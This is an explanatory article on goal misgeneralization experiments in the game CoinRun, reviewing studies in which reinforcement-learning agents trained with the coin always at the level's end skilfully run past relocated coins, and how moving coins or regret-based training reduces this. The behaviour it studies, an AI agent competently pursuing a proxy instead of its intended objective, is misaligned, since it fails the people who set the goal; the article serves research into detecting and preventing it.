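# Coin relocation experiments on CoinRun agents

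## The CoinRun game and how its agents are trained

Some agents learn the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, these agents tend to run past it to the end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) presented this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as one of the first experimental demonstrations of agents that keep their skills in unfamiliar conditions but pursue the wrong goal.

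The agents are small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. The network plays the game, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely next time. It is easy to see that the agents miss the coin, but harder to determine what they are doing instead. An agent that runs past a coin might be heading for the end of the level or for the wall there, or it might have learned only to keep going right. The answer depends on details of the game and the training that are easy to overlook.

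### What a level contains

CoinRun is a platform game similar to a simplified *Sonic the Hedgehog*. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI built it to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played, and described it in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary buzzsaws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms with lava at the bottom can all kill the character along the way. The levels also contain harmless boxes, which the character can walk past or land on.

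In the version that Langosco and colleagues used, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. It gets no reward for moving through the level, and there is no penalty for dying beyond losing the chance to reach the coin. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character touches the coin, dies or runs out of time. The 2018 game had a time limit of 1,000 steps, and Cobbe and colleagues estimated that an optimal player needs between 50 and 500, depending on the level. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a shorter account for general readers, gives an average of about 100 steps per episode.

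The coin stands beside a tall wall at the end of the level, and touching the coin ends the episode. During training, an agent therefore never reaches the end of a level and finds the coin missing. The agent sees only the part of the level around its character, which is centred in the image, so the coin is off screen for much of an episode. Even an agent that pursued the coin perfectly would have to move right until the coin came into view.

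### Why a program generates the levels

CoinRun uses procedural generation, in which a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always yields the same level. In the 2018 game, the program first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then chooses how many sections the level has, how long and high each section is, and how often obstacles appear. There are about four billion possible seeds, so an agent can play a new level in every training episode.

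Varying the levels is meant to stop agents from memorizing them. A network that practises on only a few levels can learn which buttons to press at which moment, which doesn't help it on other levels. Cobbe and colleagues measured this effect in 2018 by changing the number of practice levels. With the larger of their two main network designs, agents that practised on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels but only 67% of new ones. With 4,000 practice levels, the figures were 98% and 96%, and with a new level in every episode, both were 98%.

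A year later, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) made the same point with a harsher test in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. They had assembled the Procgen Benchmark, a suite of 16 procedurally generated games, the first of which was CoinRun. In one experiment, they trained agents on a single fixed sequence of levels, and an agent had to complete each level to reach the next. In most of the games, the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers then drew the sequence at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the levels in general.

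For the relocation experiments, Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels, enough for the agents to learn to jump and dodge on unfamiliar terrain. The generator varies the terrain, obstacles and artwork, but always puts the coin at the right-hand end. The test levels in the 2018 and 2019 studies came from the same generator as the practice levels. A high score on them is therefore good evidence that an agent can cross unfamiliar terrain, but not evidence of what it is trying to reach.

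Two slightly different versions of CoinRun are in use. In the original, two small squares in the top left corner of the picture show, by their shade, how fast the character is moving horizontally and vertically, which a single still frame would not otherwise reveal. The Procgen version omits the squares, and Cobbe and colleagues judge that this makes the game significantly harder. Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen version for their tests, whereas some of the best-known work on the internals of a CoinRun network used the original. For a network trained with the squares, Procgen levels look different from the training levels even when the coin is in its usual place.

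### The network and what an update does

At every step the agent receives one 64 by 64 pixel colour image. A convolutional network processes the image by sliding small learned filters across it and combining their responses layer by layer. The network has no memory, so it chooses each action from the current frame alone.

The network produces two outputs from the same shared layers. The actor gives a probability for each available action, such as moving right or jumping. The critic gives a single number, the value estimate, which predicts how much reward is still to come. Since only the coin gives reward, the value estimate is effectively the estimated chance of getting the coin multiplied by the coin's reward, discounted by 0.1% for each step of delay. A coin 100 steps away counts for about 90% of its full value, and one 500 steps away for about 61%, so training somewhat favors reaching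 the coin quickly.

The agents are trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which works in rounds. In each round the current network plays many copies of the game in parallel for 256 steps each, choosing actions at random according to the actor's probabilities. The algorithm then compares the result of each action with the critic's prediction. It adjusts the network to make the action more likely in similar pictures if the result was better than predicted, and less likely if it was worse. The word "proximal" refers to a limit on these adjustments. Once an action's probability has changed by about a fifth since the start of the round, the training objective gives no further benefit for moving it in the same direction. In the same round, the algorithm also moves the critic's predictions closer to the rewards received, and a small bonus for unpredictable play helps keep the actor from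 favouring the same actions too early. The algorithm then discards the recorded steps and starts the next round. Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million game steps, which took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

During training, PPO evaluates every action against the critic's value estimates. At test time, the researchers stop adjusting the network, and the actor's probabilities alone determine each move. The critic may therefore assign a high value to a spot that the agent walks straight past. Although the actor and critic share most of the network, a finding about one does not automatically hold for the other.

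### Four rules that earn the same reward

In every ordinary training level the coin, the end of the level and the wall lie in the same place, and that place is to the right. At least four rules therefore fit everything that happens in training:

- go to the coin, wherever it lies;
- go to the far right end of the level, as a place (the end-of-level reading);
- go to the tall wall at the end (the wall reading);
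- keep moving right, with no destination (the move-right reading).

Combined with the same skill at jumping and dodging, each of these rules brings the character to the coin and earns the 10 points. PPO learns only from the pictures, the actions and the rewards, so when two rules lead to the same actions and rewards, the designers' intention cannot make an update favour one of them. Which rule the network learns depends instead on how easily networks of this kind pick up each one. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to favour rules that rely on simpler features of the picture, or that offer a target more often than a single coin at the end does.

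There is some evidence that agents easily learn to go right. To find out what score an agent can get without seeing the game, Cobbe and colleagues trained one on each Procgen game with the picture masked out. In CoinRun, the score was 5 out of 10. Since an episode gives a reward of either 10 or nothing, the blind agent must have collected the coin in about half of the levels, almost certainly by pressing right and jumping. A network that can see still has to learn when to jump, but a rule that ignores coins can earn half of the available reward.

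Moving the coin to a random reachable spot distinguishes the rule about the coin from the other three, but it doesn't distinguish those three from one another, because an agent following any of them would go past the coin to the end of the level. An experimenter has to alter the wall to distinguish the wall rule from the direction rule. The end-of-level and move-right rules are even harder to distinguish, since in an ordinary level an agent that keeps moving right stops at the end. Langosco and colleagues describe their agent's objective both as navigating to the right-hand end of the level and as "move right". A network could also follow a mixture of rules, such as a strong habit of going right with a weak pull towards any coin nearby.

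### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues define terms for these cases. The intended objective is what the agent is rewarded for in training, here collecting the coin. The behavioural objective is what the agent appears to pursue. A proxy is something that coincides with the intended objective in training but can differ from it elsewhere, as the right-hand end of the level does once the coin has moved. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in new conditions because it still competently pursues something other than the intended objective. A badly written reward is not the cause, since CoinRun rewards the agent only for collecting the coin.

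A capability failure in CoinRun, on the other hand, means that the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues illustrate this with an agent whose visual input they corrupted by changing the contrast. An agent that clears every obstacle but leaves the coin behind has not failed in this way, because it plays the game well while pursuing something that earns no reward.

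"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" names two conditions necessary for goal misgeneralization. Training must be varied enough to produce skills that still work in new environments, and there must be a proxy that tracks the reward in training but stops tracking it later. CoinRun meets both conditions almost by design. They are not sufficient, though, since a network could still learn to go for the coin.

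The phrase "appears to serve" leaves room for dispute, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it exact. They compare two probabilities for a recorded path τ through the environment. P(τ | agent) is the probability of τ if it came from something pursuing a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. P(τ | device) is the probability of τ if it came from a fixed table of reactions with no goal, averaged over all such tables. On their definition, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average over its paths, P(τ | agent) is greater than P(τ | device). They checked this in a simple 20-by-20 grid. The probability that an agent had produced the path was 0.9999 for paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, and 0.07 for paths that mostly wandered at random.

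They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and they concede that it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Instead, they proposed a behavioural objective that fits what the agent does, and argued that showing a plausible one exists was enough for their purposes. The definition is also relevant to choosing among the readings. A bare rule to press right, whatever the picture shows, looks more like a fixed table of reactions than the pursuit of a goal, so it is less obvious on the move-right reading than on the other two that the agent has a wrong goal.

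## The first relocation test

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on ordinary levels, then ran them on levels that differed only in the coin's position, which the generator chose at random from the spots the character could reach. The idea came from Lee Sharkey, one of a group of researchers who met through the AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The group released its first results in 2021 and called the behaviour an "objective robustness failure". By the time the work appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2022, they had renamed it goal misgeneralization, a term they took from a then-forthcoming paper by Shah and colleagues.

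### How the test worked

The agents had never encountered a relocated coin in their 200 million training steps. Their networks stayed fixed during the test, so they could not learn from the coins they missed. The paper describes no other change to the levels, so the agents faced familiar kinds of terrain and enemies, and a familiar wall at the end.

The coin had to be reachable for the test to be informative. If terrain had sealed off some coins, even an agent pursuing them would have missed them.

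On a test level, an agent that has passed the coin reaches a wall with nothing beside it. The episode continues, because Cobbe and colleagues did not program it to stop at the end of the level. Reaching the end doesn't change the reward either, so the researchers had to count it separately.

The score alone would have been a poor measure because it doesn't distinguish between very different failures. An agent's average score on the test levels is ten times the share of coins it collects, so an agent that falls into the first lava pit scores 0, and so does one that clears every obstacle and runs past the coin to the far wall.

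Training depends partly on chance, so the researchers repeated it with different random seeds, which fix the chance elements. They report the same behaviour each time, so the result does not rest on a single unusual network. Langosco and colleagues report ten seeds in the ICML version of the paper, but in a later version they say only that there were several.

### What the agents did

On ordinary levels, the trained agents ran and jumped to the end and took the coin. On the test levels, they mostly dodged the enemies, crossed the chasms and finished at the far right without taking the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", though in a caption they say, more cautiously, that it "often skips the coin".

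The agents sometimes picked up coins by running or jumping into them on the way to the right, and the researchers treated these pickups as accidents. How often this happens depends on where the coins are, since a coin on the ground in a narrow passage is hard to avoid but one on a high ledge is easy to pass under. An agent's view is also limited, so it may miss some coins because they never appear on screen.

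The researchers also tested a CoinRun model that OpenAI had published with a study of its internals. In that study, the network seemed to attach value to the coin, so it might not make the same mistake as the researchers' own agents. On the modified levels, it behaved just like those agents and went past the coin to the end, unless it bumped into the coin by accident.

This makes it unlikely that the behaviour came from a quirk of the group's own training code. However, the rerun was informal, and the researchers reported no counts for it. It also changed the game version along with the coin's position. OpenAI had trained its model on the original game, but the relocated-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which lacked the speed squares. The network still reached the end of the level, so it evidently kept its skills without the squares, but it is unknown whether losing them made it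 less responsive to coins.

The website *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies the paper by Shah and colleagues, has another example. They too trained an agent with the coin only at the end of the level, and the agent still went to the end when they moved the coin. They describe their videos as "cherry-picked", so the videos illustrate the behaviour but don't show how common it is.

### Three ways for a rollout to end

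To go beyond videos, the researchers had to sort rollouts by outcome. On a level with a relocated coin there are three possibilities:

- the agent collects the coin;
- the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, which Langosco and colleagues count as goal misgeneralization;
- the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither, which they count as a capability failure.

An episode runs out of time both when the agent is trapped in a pit and when it has passed the coin and stands at the far wall. Only the character's position distinguishes the two cases.

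The classes are based on results, so they don't show why an agent acted as it did. The first class includes both agents that took a detour to fetch the coin and agents that happened to land on it. The third includes agents that died on the way to the coin as well as those that died on the way to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues plot how often the second and third outcomes occurred for a series of agents, some of which had trained with a share of the coins moved. The relevant agents here are at the left edge of the graph and had trained with no coins moved. The graph has no curve for coins collected, and subtracting both failure rates from 100% may well give a wrong answer, because the two rates seem to come from different levels.

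In the paper, the researchers say they counted misgeneralization on levels with relocated coins but capability failures on the training levels, where the coin is typically at the end. In 2021, they had instead described running all the agents on levels with relocated coins and then reporting how often each kind of failure occurred. The two descriptions conflict, and the researchers do not explain the difference. The later description is probably the better guide because it specifies which levels were used for each outcome.

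The discrepancy matters because moving the coin can change how often an agent dies. An agent that touches a coin halfway through a level finishes the episode there and never faces the remaining obstacles, which should lower the death rate. But a coin in an unusual place might make the agent mistime a jump, which would raise the rate. A count on training levels misses both effects. In the ICML version, the researchers say that goal misgeneralization can be a serious problem "even when capability generalization failures are rare". If the paper's description is right, their CoinRun count measures the frequency of such failures only on levels where the coin is in its usual place.

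These problems don't undermine the main observation, because agents that regularly cross a whole level, past enemies and lava, have plainly kept their skills. They do mean that readers can't work out from the graph exactly what share of the relocated coins the agents collected.

### Coins collected by accident

Even an exact share of coins collected would be hard to interpret, because it depends on the layout of the levels as well as the agent's behavior. An agent that collects a third of the relocated coins might sometimes go after them, or a third of the coins might just lie where any character heading right would touch them. The same agent would score higher if the generator put more coins at ground level.

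Langosco and colleagues therefore added a baseline by estimating how often a policy (a rule for choosing actions) would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. Such a policy cannot seek or avoid the coin, so it touches the coin only by accident. An agent that ignores coins should touch them about as often as this policy does, and an agent that seeks them should touch them more often.

An example with invented counts shows how the comparison works. The numbers below are not from any experiment.

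| Outcome on 1,000 levels with relocated coins (invented) | Policy that cannot see the coin | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Coin collected | 300 | 380 |
| Coin missed, end reached | 620 | 540 |
| Neither | 80 | 80 |

The baseline shows that a policy blind to coins would have collected 300 of them, so only 80 of the agent's 380 pickups, or 8% of the levels, need explaining. A pickup rate of 30% would have been no sign that the agent was reacting to coins. The same gap appears among the failures, where the agent misses the coin and reaches the end on 54% of levels, against 62% for the blind policy.

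The 80 extra pickups are also a net figure. For example, seeing the coin might have led the agent to 100 coins it would otherwise have missed and away from 20 it would otherwise have collected.

Whether a gap like this could be chance depends on the number of levels. With 1,000 levels drawn independently for each policy, the standard error of the difference between 62% and 54% is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 8-point gap is unlikely to be chance. With 100 levels each, the standard error is about 7 points, and the gap could easily be noise. The researchers do not say how many rollouts they used for each point on their graph.

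### Agents below the baseline

Even agents trained only with the coin at the end misgeneralized somewhat less often than the baseline, which counts slightly against the claim that the agents ignore coins. Langosco and colleagues report this in a single sentence, without a figure for the gap, and do not discuss it further.

Taken at face value, the result means that seeing the coin made some difference. An agent that ignored coins would have matched the baseline, apart from chance. The result is consistent with an agent that follows a mixture of rules, including a weak pull towards coins. It would be surprising if training had left no trace of the coin, because every successful episode ended with the character touching one. A coin was always close by during the last few actions before each reward, and PPO reinforced those actions in images that contained it. A network could have learned to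 jump in a certain way when a coin is near, which would help it catch coins close to its path even if it never left that path to fetch one.

There are also less interesting explanations, because Langosco and colleagues do not say which policy they used to calculate the baseline. The cleanest choice would have been the trained agent itself, playing levels where the coin is invisible but the game still records contact with it. They might instead have used a scripted policy that always moves right. That would make the comparison less clear, because two policies that both ignore coins can still hit different numbers of them. A character that jumps constantly passes through more of the level than one that stays on the ground, so it touches more coins by accident. If the trained agent jumped more than the baseline policy, it could fall below the baseline without reacting to coins. A later retest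 explicitly compared agents with a policy that always moves right.

The way the baseline was calculated could also produce a gap. The researchers describe the baseline as the rate at which a policy would capture an invisible coin, but they compare it with the rate at which agents miss the coin and reach the end. They must have converted one rate into the other, and they don't say how. In the invented example, the blind policy captures 30% of the coins. The baseline is 62% if it counts only the levels where the policy misses the coin and reaches the end, and 70% if it also counts the 80 levels where the policy dies or gets stuck. With a 70% baseline, even the blind policy, at 62%, would seem to misgeneralize less than the baseline, because it dies or gets stuck on some levels.

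The gap is only weak evidence that the agents respond to coins, but it is a reason to avoid saying that they ignore coins completely, which is a stronger claim than the rest of the evidence requires. A direct check would run the same agent on the same levels with and without the coin visible and count how often the outcome changes. Even a clear difference would show only that the agent is sensitive to the coin, because a network may react to something on the screen without trying to reach it.

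The baseline also gives only the lower end of the scale, which is the share of coins an agent would collect without trying. The upper end is the share a capable agent would collect if it were trying. This would be below 100%, because even a capable agent sometimes dies or misses a coin that is off screen. The agents trained with some coins moved are a better guide to the upper end.

### What the test says about the agent's goal

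Langosco and colleagues conclude from the agent's behaviour on relocated coins that it has learned to "move right" rather than to move to the coin. The behaviour is good evidence that the agent has not learned to move to the coin, since an agent that was mainly after coins would not run past so many that it could reach. But the test does not establish that the agent has learned to move right, because moving the coin cannot separate the move-right reading from the end-of-level and wall readings.

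In 2021, the researchers described the agent's goal as reaching the far right end of the level. They suggested that training favours this goal because it requires simpler actions. The agent just has to go as far right as possible, whereas to pursue the coin it must first recognize one in the picture. This is a plausible reason for a network to learn a direction before an object, but the relocation test does not check it. The explanation also fits a goal of moving right at least as well as it fits the researchers' proposed goal of reaching the end of the level.

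Their formal comparison of agents and devices does not settle the question either, because they ran it only on the small grid. Every square the character could occupy was equally likely in advance to be the goal. An agent moved towards its goal but took a random step with probability ε, and the calculation averaged over every value of ε from 0 to 1. A device chose its next step based only on the type of cell in front of it.

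In this check, the researchers imitated goal misgeneralization by taking the shortest path from a random starting point to the square where the goal used to be, rather than using paths from trained networks. The criterion detected the failure in these clean, artificial paths, but a CoinRun rollout is much messier, with jumps, pauses and accidental pickups.

The same framework gives a way to compare particular goals. If R is a possible goal and τ is the path that the agent took, then

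P(R | τ) ∝ P(τ | R) × P(R).

In words, the probability of a goal after seeing the path is proportional to how well the goal predicts the path, multiplied by how probable the goal was beforehand. For CoinRun, a rollout that runs past a visible, reachable coin would count heavily against the coin as the goal. The end of the level and the wall are another matter. As long as the wall stands at the end, both goals predict the same path, so P(τ | end) equals P(τ | wall) and

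P(end | τ) / P(wall | τ) = P(end) / P(wall).

The ratio after the test is the same as the ratio before it. A thousand more rollouts with relocated coins would leave it unchanged.

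## Training with some of the coins moved

The obvious remedy for goal misgeneralization in CoinRun is to move the coin in some of the training levels. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the first version of the group's paper, tested how many levels this takes. The researchers trained agents with the coin at a random spot in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels, then tested each agent on levels where the coin was always at a random spot.

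Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made misgeneralization much rarer, and moving it in more levels made it rarer still. The rate at 2% was about a third of the rate at 0%, based on an informal reading of the graph. Koch and colleagues conclude that the agents learn to pursue the coin instead of the end of the level.

They are probably right, although the graph has no curve for coins collected. Capability failures also seem to become more frequent in the 2021 results as more coins are moved, so some agents that no longer ran past the coin may have died before reaching it. A detour to a ledge or over an extra gap is riskier than the direct route, so learning to go after coins could itself lead to more deaths.

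### What a policy loses by ignoring coins

It may seem surprising that so few levels make a difference. Suppose that a share α of the training levels have a relocated coin. A policy that seeks coins collects a fraction s of the relocated ones, and a policy that ignores coins collects a fraction b by accident. If the two do equally well on ordinary levels, their average rewards per episode differ by

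10 × α × (s − b).

With invented but plausible values of s = 0.95 and b = 0.30, the two policies differ by 0.13 points at α = 2%. If both average 9.5 on ordinary levels, the policy that ignores coins averages 9.37 overall, 1.4% less than the other policy. At α = 10%, the gap would be 0.65 points.

A loss of 1.4% is small, but with no relocated coins the loss is exactly zero. The loss adds up over a long training run. An agent that misses the coin and stands at the wall uses up its time limit, so the episode lasts about 1,000 steps instead of the usual 100. If that happens on six in ten of the relocated-coin levels, these episodes make up 1.2% of all episodes but about 11% of all steps. In 200 million steps, the agent would play roughly 1.8 million episodes, some 36,000 of them with a relocated coin.

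Training still has to link the missing reward to the moment when the agent passed the coin. PPO makes an action more or less likely depending on whether the steps that follow go better or worse than the critic predicted. With the settings that Langosco and colleagues used, the weight on these prediction errors shrinks by about 5% per step, so an error 50 steps after an action has only 7% of its full weight. If the error comes at the wall, it therefore hardly affects the action that missed the coin. But once the critic has learned to predict less reward after the agent passes a coin, its estimate drops at that moment, and PPO makes the actions just before it less likely. This is how the algorithm should work in principle, but the researchers did not track how the agents' response to coins developed.

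In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem based on similar arithmetic. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still lose more than some amount C on the intended objective. Suppose a share α of training levels is distinguishing, and training finds some policy within ε of the best possible average reward. A proxy policy loses nothing on ordinary training levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α ≤ ε, the policies that training could find therefore include one that pursues the proxy perfectly on new levels after training. If a share β of the new levels is distinguishing, that policy's average loss on the new levels is more than βC.

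When 2% of coins are moved in CoinRun, the theorem implies that the score alone can rule out a policy that ignores coins only if training comes within 0.02 of the best possible average. With the accidental pickups assumed above, this margin shrinks to 0.013. The theorem describes the worst case training could produce without estimating how likely it is, and the CoinRun agents did better than this worst case.

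Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite the CoinRun experiment as showing that moving 2% of the coins prevents goal misgeneralization. The experiment doesn't establish 2% as a threshold, because misgeneralization fell further when more of the coins were moved. They also say that the researchers did not try smaller shares, but the 2021 version lists agents trained with 1% of the coins moved.

### Moving every coin a short way

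In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind replicated the experiment but varied how far the coin could move rather than how often it moved. They chose a starting point along the level and placed the coin at random between there and the right-hand end, in steps of 10% of the level's length. They then dropped the coin until it landed on something solid.

Agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. If the three positions in that range (80%, 90% and 100%) were equally likely, the coin was away from the end in two thirds of the training levels. That is far more often than in the 2% experiment, although the coins were moved only a short way.

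Shah and colleagues also departed from the original study by using a different reinforcement learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They used about 100 million training levels, trained ten agents with different random seeds for each condition, and kept the best-scoring version of each. They then measured the average reward, out of 10, over 1,000 episodes on unfamiliar levels, testing every combination of training and test ranges for the coin's position. Agents that had trained with the coin only at the end scored poorly when it was in the middle. Even mild variation in the coin's position during training was enough to produce the intended behaviour.

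This result is stronger evidence than a high score on familiar coin positions would be, because a rule such as "go to the last fifth of the level and search there" would have worked throughout training but failed when the coin lay near the start. The agents had never encountered a coin there, so they must have been responding to the coin itself. The accompanying website, *Goal Misgeneralization*, has randomly selected videos of both kinds of agent.

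In the replication, Shah and colleagues also tested directly whether the end-only agents react to coins. When they made the coin invisible, the agents earned almost the same reward as before. They infer that the agents had been hitting coins by chance on their way to the end. This weakens the hint in the original study that its agents were slightly drawn to coins. It doesn't settle the question, because those agents had no memory and learned by a different algorithm.

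### Why the corner of a maze is harder to unlearn

In the same 2022 paper as the CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues found a proxy that was much harder to remove in the Procgen game Maze, where the agent is rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. They trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and varied the size of the region from 1 to 16. The agents kept favouring the corner until the region was quite large.

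This is surprising because even a region of a few squares takes the cheese out of the exact corner in most training mazes, a far larger share than 2%. The likely explanation is that a policy loses little reward by going to the corner first when the cheese is close by. It can then search the area, and with the discount of 0.1% per step, finding the cheese ten steps late reduces the reward by only about 1%. A CoinRun agent that runs past a coin and stops at the wall gets no reward, however close the coin was to the end of the level.

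If this is right, the number of levels in which the coin or cheese has moved is a poor measure of how strongly the training discourages a proxy, because it leaves out how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy on those levels. Langosco and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the two games differ in other ways, such as how the agent moves.

Later experiments also suggest that 2% is not a general figure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid-world environments, all of them mazes with a mouse as the agent, and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. The network design was similar to the one in the CoinRun experiments, and the training algorithm was again PPO. They tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels:

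- when the cheese was usually in the top left corner, agents misgeneralized until about 10% of training levels had it elsewhere;
- when the cheese usually lay on a dish, about 1% of levels with the two apart was enough;
- when the mouse had to collect keys to open chests, and keys were usually scarce, agents collected too many keys until about 10% of levels had more keys than chests.

Training for much longer made agents in the dish environment slightly more robust, so even within one environment there is no fixed threshold.

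### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The designer of CoinRun can move coins because the proxy is obvious once someone has pointed it out. In a less familiar task, the designer may not know which levels would reveal a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding such levels through regret, the gap between the best achievable reward on a level and the reward that the current policy earns:

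regret(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ).

Here V is the expected reward, π is the current policy, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In CoinRun, a policy that skilfully runs to the end has almost no regret on an ordinary level, but its regret can be close to 10 on a level with a relocated coin. A program that selects levels for high regret would therefore favour levels with relocated coins, even without any information about which object matters.

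In this method, an adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the policy is trained to keep that regret small. In theory this works however rare the distinguishing levels are. Any policy within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret also earns within ε of the best possible reward after training, provided the adversary could choose from the levels the policy meets then. A policy that ignored the cheese would not meet this standard, because the adversary could keep choosing levels where the cheese is away from the corner.

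In practice, the adversary has to find the levels and estimate their regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one version that samples levels and replays those with high regret, and another that also edits them. When the cheese was in its usual corner in 99% of levels, all the regret-based methods avoided misgeneralization, but ordinary training did not. The best combination, an editing adversary given the exact highest achievable reward, was robust in all three mazes even when only 0.001% of levels were distinguishing.

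A designer would rarely have that exact knowledge. The practical alternative is to use the highest reward that any agent has yet earned on the level, which underestimates the regret if no agent has played the level well. In the keys environment, this underestimate made the editing adversary do worse than ordinary training. The adversary also can't replay levels it never encounters, so if every training level has the cheese in the corner, replay doesn't help, and editing helps only if the edits can move the cheese.

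These experiments support the method only in small mazes. An adversary for CoinRun would also need levels with relocated coins to choose from, so it could reduce the designer's work, but the designer would still need a generator that can move the coin.

### Why the agents learn the proxy at all

When some coins are moved, training selects against the proxy, but this doesn't explain why agents favour the proxy when training rewards both goals equally. Besides the simplicity of going right, Koch and colleagues list other conditions that make a proxy more likely. The proxy may be easier to predict than the intended objective, or it may be dense, giving frequent feedback while the true reward is rare. The proxy in CoinRun is dense, since an agent can move right at almost every step but collects a coin only once. They also suggest that a larger network might cope better if the true reward is hard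 to predict.

None of the CoinRun experiments tested these reasons separately. Researchers could test simplicity by making the coin easier or harder to see, and density by adding small rewards along the way. The closest existing experiment on density is the keys-and-chests game in the original study. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it only for opening chests. When keys became plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect them all. They suggest that it learned to value keys partly because keys gave a more frequent signal, but they did not test this by varying the frequency.

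If the network had great difficulty recognizing coins, moving 2% of them during training would probably not have been enough to teach it to recognize them. The agents seem more likely to have ignored coins because recognizing them didn't help a policy that already reached them by going right.

The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which summarizes a discussion between two summer school participants, gives a more specific account of simplicity. The participants suspect that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's parameters. More settings of the parameters then produce that goal, so training is more likely to find one of them. With three parameters, for instance, fixing one leaves a surface and fixing two leaves a line, and a search is more likely to hit the surface.

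Their CoinRun example makes the conclusion look easier to reach than it is. They compare "go to the end of the level" with "pick up coin and go to end of level", and the second is more complex because it contains the first. But the intended objective is just to get the coin, and it isn't obvious that this takes more parameters than going to the end. They proposed two kinds of test but had no time to run either. One would retrain many slightly altered copies of a network to see how widely the solutions spread, and the other would scramble parts of the network to see how easily the behaviour breaks.

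A reply to the post suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than how many solutions there are. In CoinRun, an untrained agent that happens to keep moving right will sometimes reach the coin, so training can reinforce that habit early. By the time the network could learn to recognize coins, it may already collect most of them, leaving little reward to gain.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of training order directly, though with coloured shapes in 8-by-8 mazes. They trained agents to reach one object, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them further on a second object. They then put the agents in mazes with pairs of objects and recorded which object each agent reached first. A single score for each object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out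 pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent even in unfamiliar mazes.

The agents generally responded more to an object's shape than to its colour. Koch and colleagues had found the opposite in a maze, where an agent trained on a yellow gem chose a yellow star over a red gem. The two studies used different objects and images, and together they suggest that no simple ranking of features will predict which proxy a network learns.

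Brown and Young also found that values from the first stage persisted, and that an existing value could inhibit a new one. Their model explains this by treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the value of the goal object to a fixed target and then stops. If all features are equally easy to learn, the update is

new weights = old weights + [(target − current value) / number of features] × features of the goal.

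With an invented target of 10 and all weights starting at zero, the model gives these results:

| Training | Black | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 |

An agent that already values crosses has less to learn about red, because it starts by giving a red cross half of its target value. By analogy, a CoinRun agent that has learned to value going right would have less to learn about the coin. If the coin were moved, going right would no longer be enough, so the agent would again have more to learn about the coin.

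The analogy is limited because in CoinRun the direction and the coin are both present from the first step of training, not introduced in separate stages, and a direction is not a visual feature like a colour. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once, with a single algorithm and network design. Order explained a fairly small part of the differences between their agents, and a version of their model without it predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

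## A retest against a policy that always moves right

In their paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a scripted policy that always moves right. They trained the agent as Langosco and colleagues had, then ran it on 50,000 new levels with relocated coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them.

The scripted policy doesn't use visual input and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, which is close to the trained agent's score.

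Always pressing right is already a fairly good way to play CoinRun, so Kahn (2023) understates this baseline in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, a report for *Fortune*, by describing it as an agent "performing random actions". *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) reports that a policy choosing among all the buttons at random finished only about three in ten ordinary levels. The agent that Cobbe and colleagues trained with the picture masked out finished about half.

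### Chance and the choice of agent

The gap between the two scores is 3.63 percentage points. If each policy played 50,000 independently drawn levels, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.5913 × 0.4087 / 50,000 + 0.5550 × 0.4450 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0031,

or 0.31 points. The gap is almost 12 times as large, and a 95% interval runs from about 3.0 to 4.2 points. Armstrong and colleagues state the number of levels for the trained agent but not for the scripted policy. Even if the scripted policy played only 5,000, the gap would be about five standard errors, so luck in the draw of levels does not explain it.

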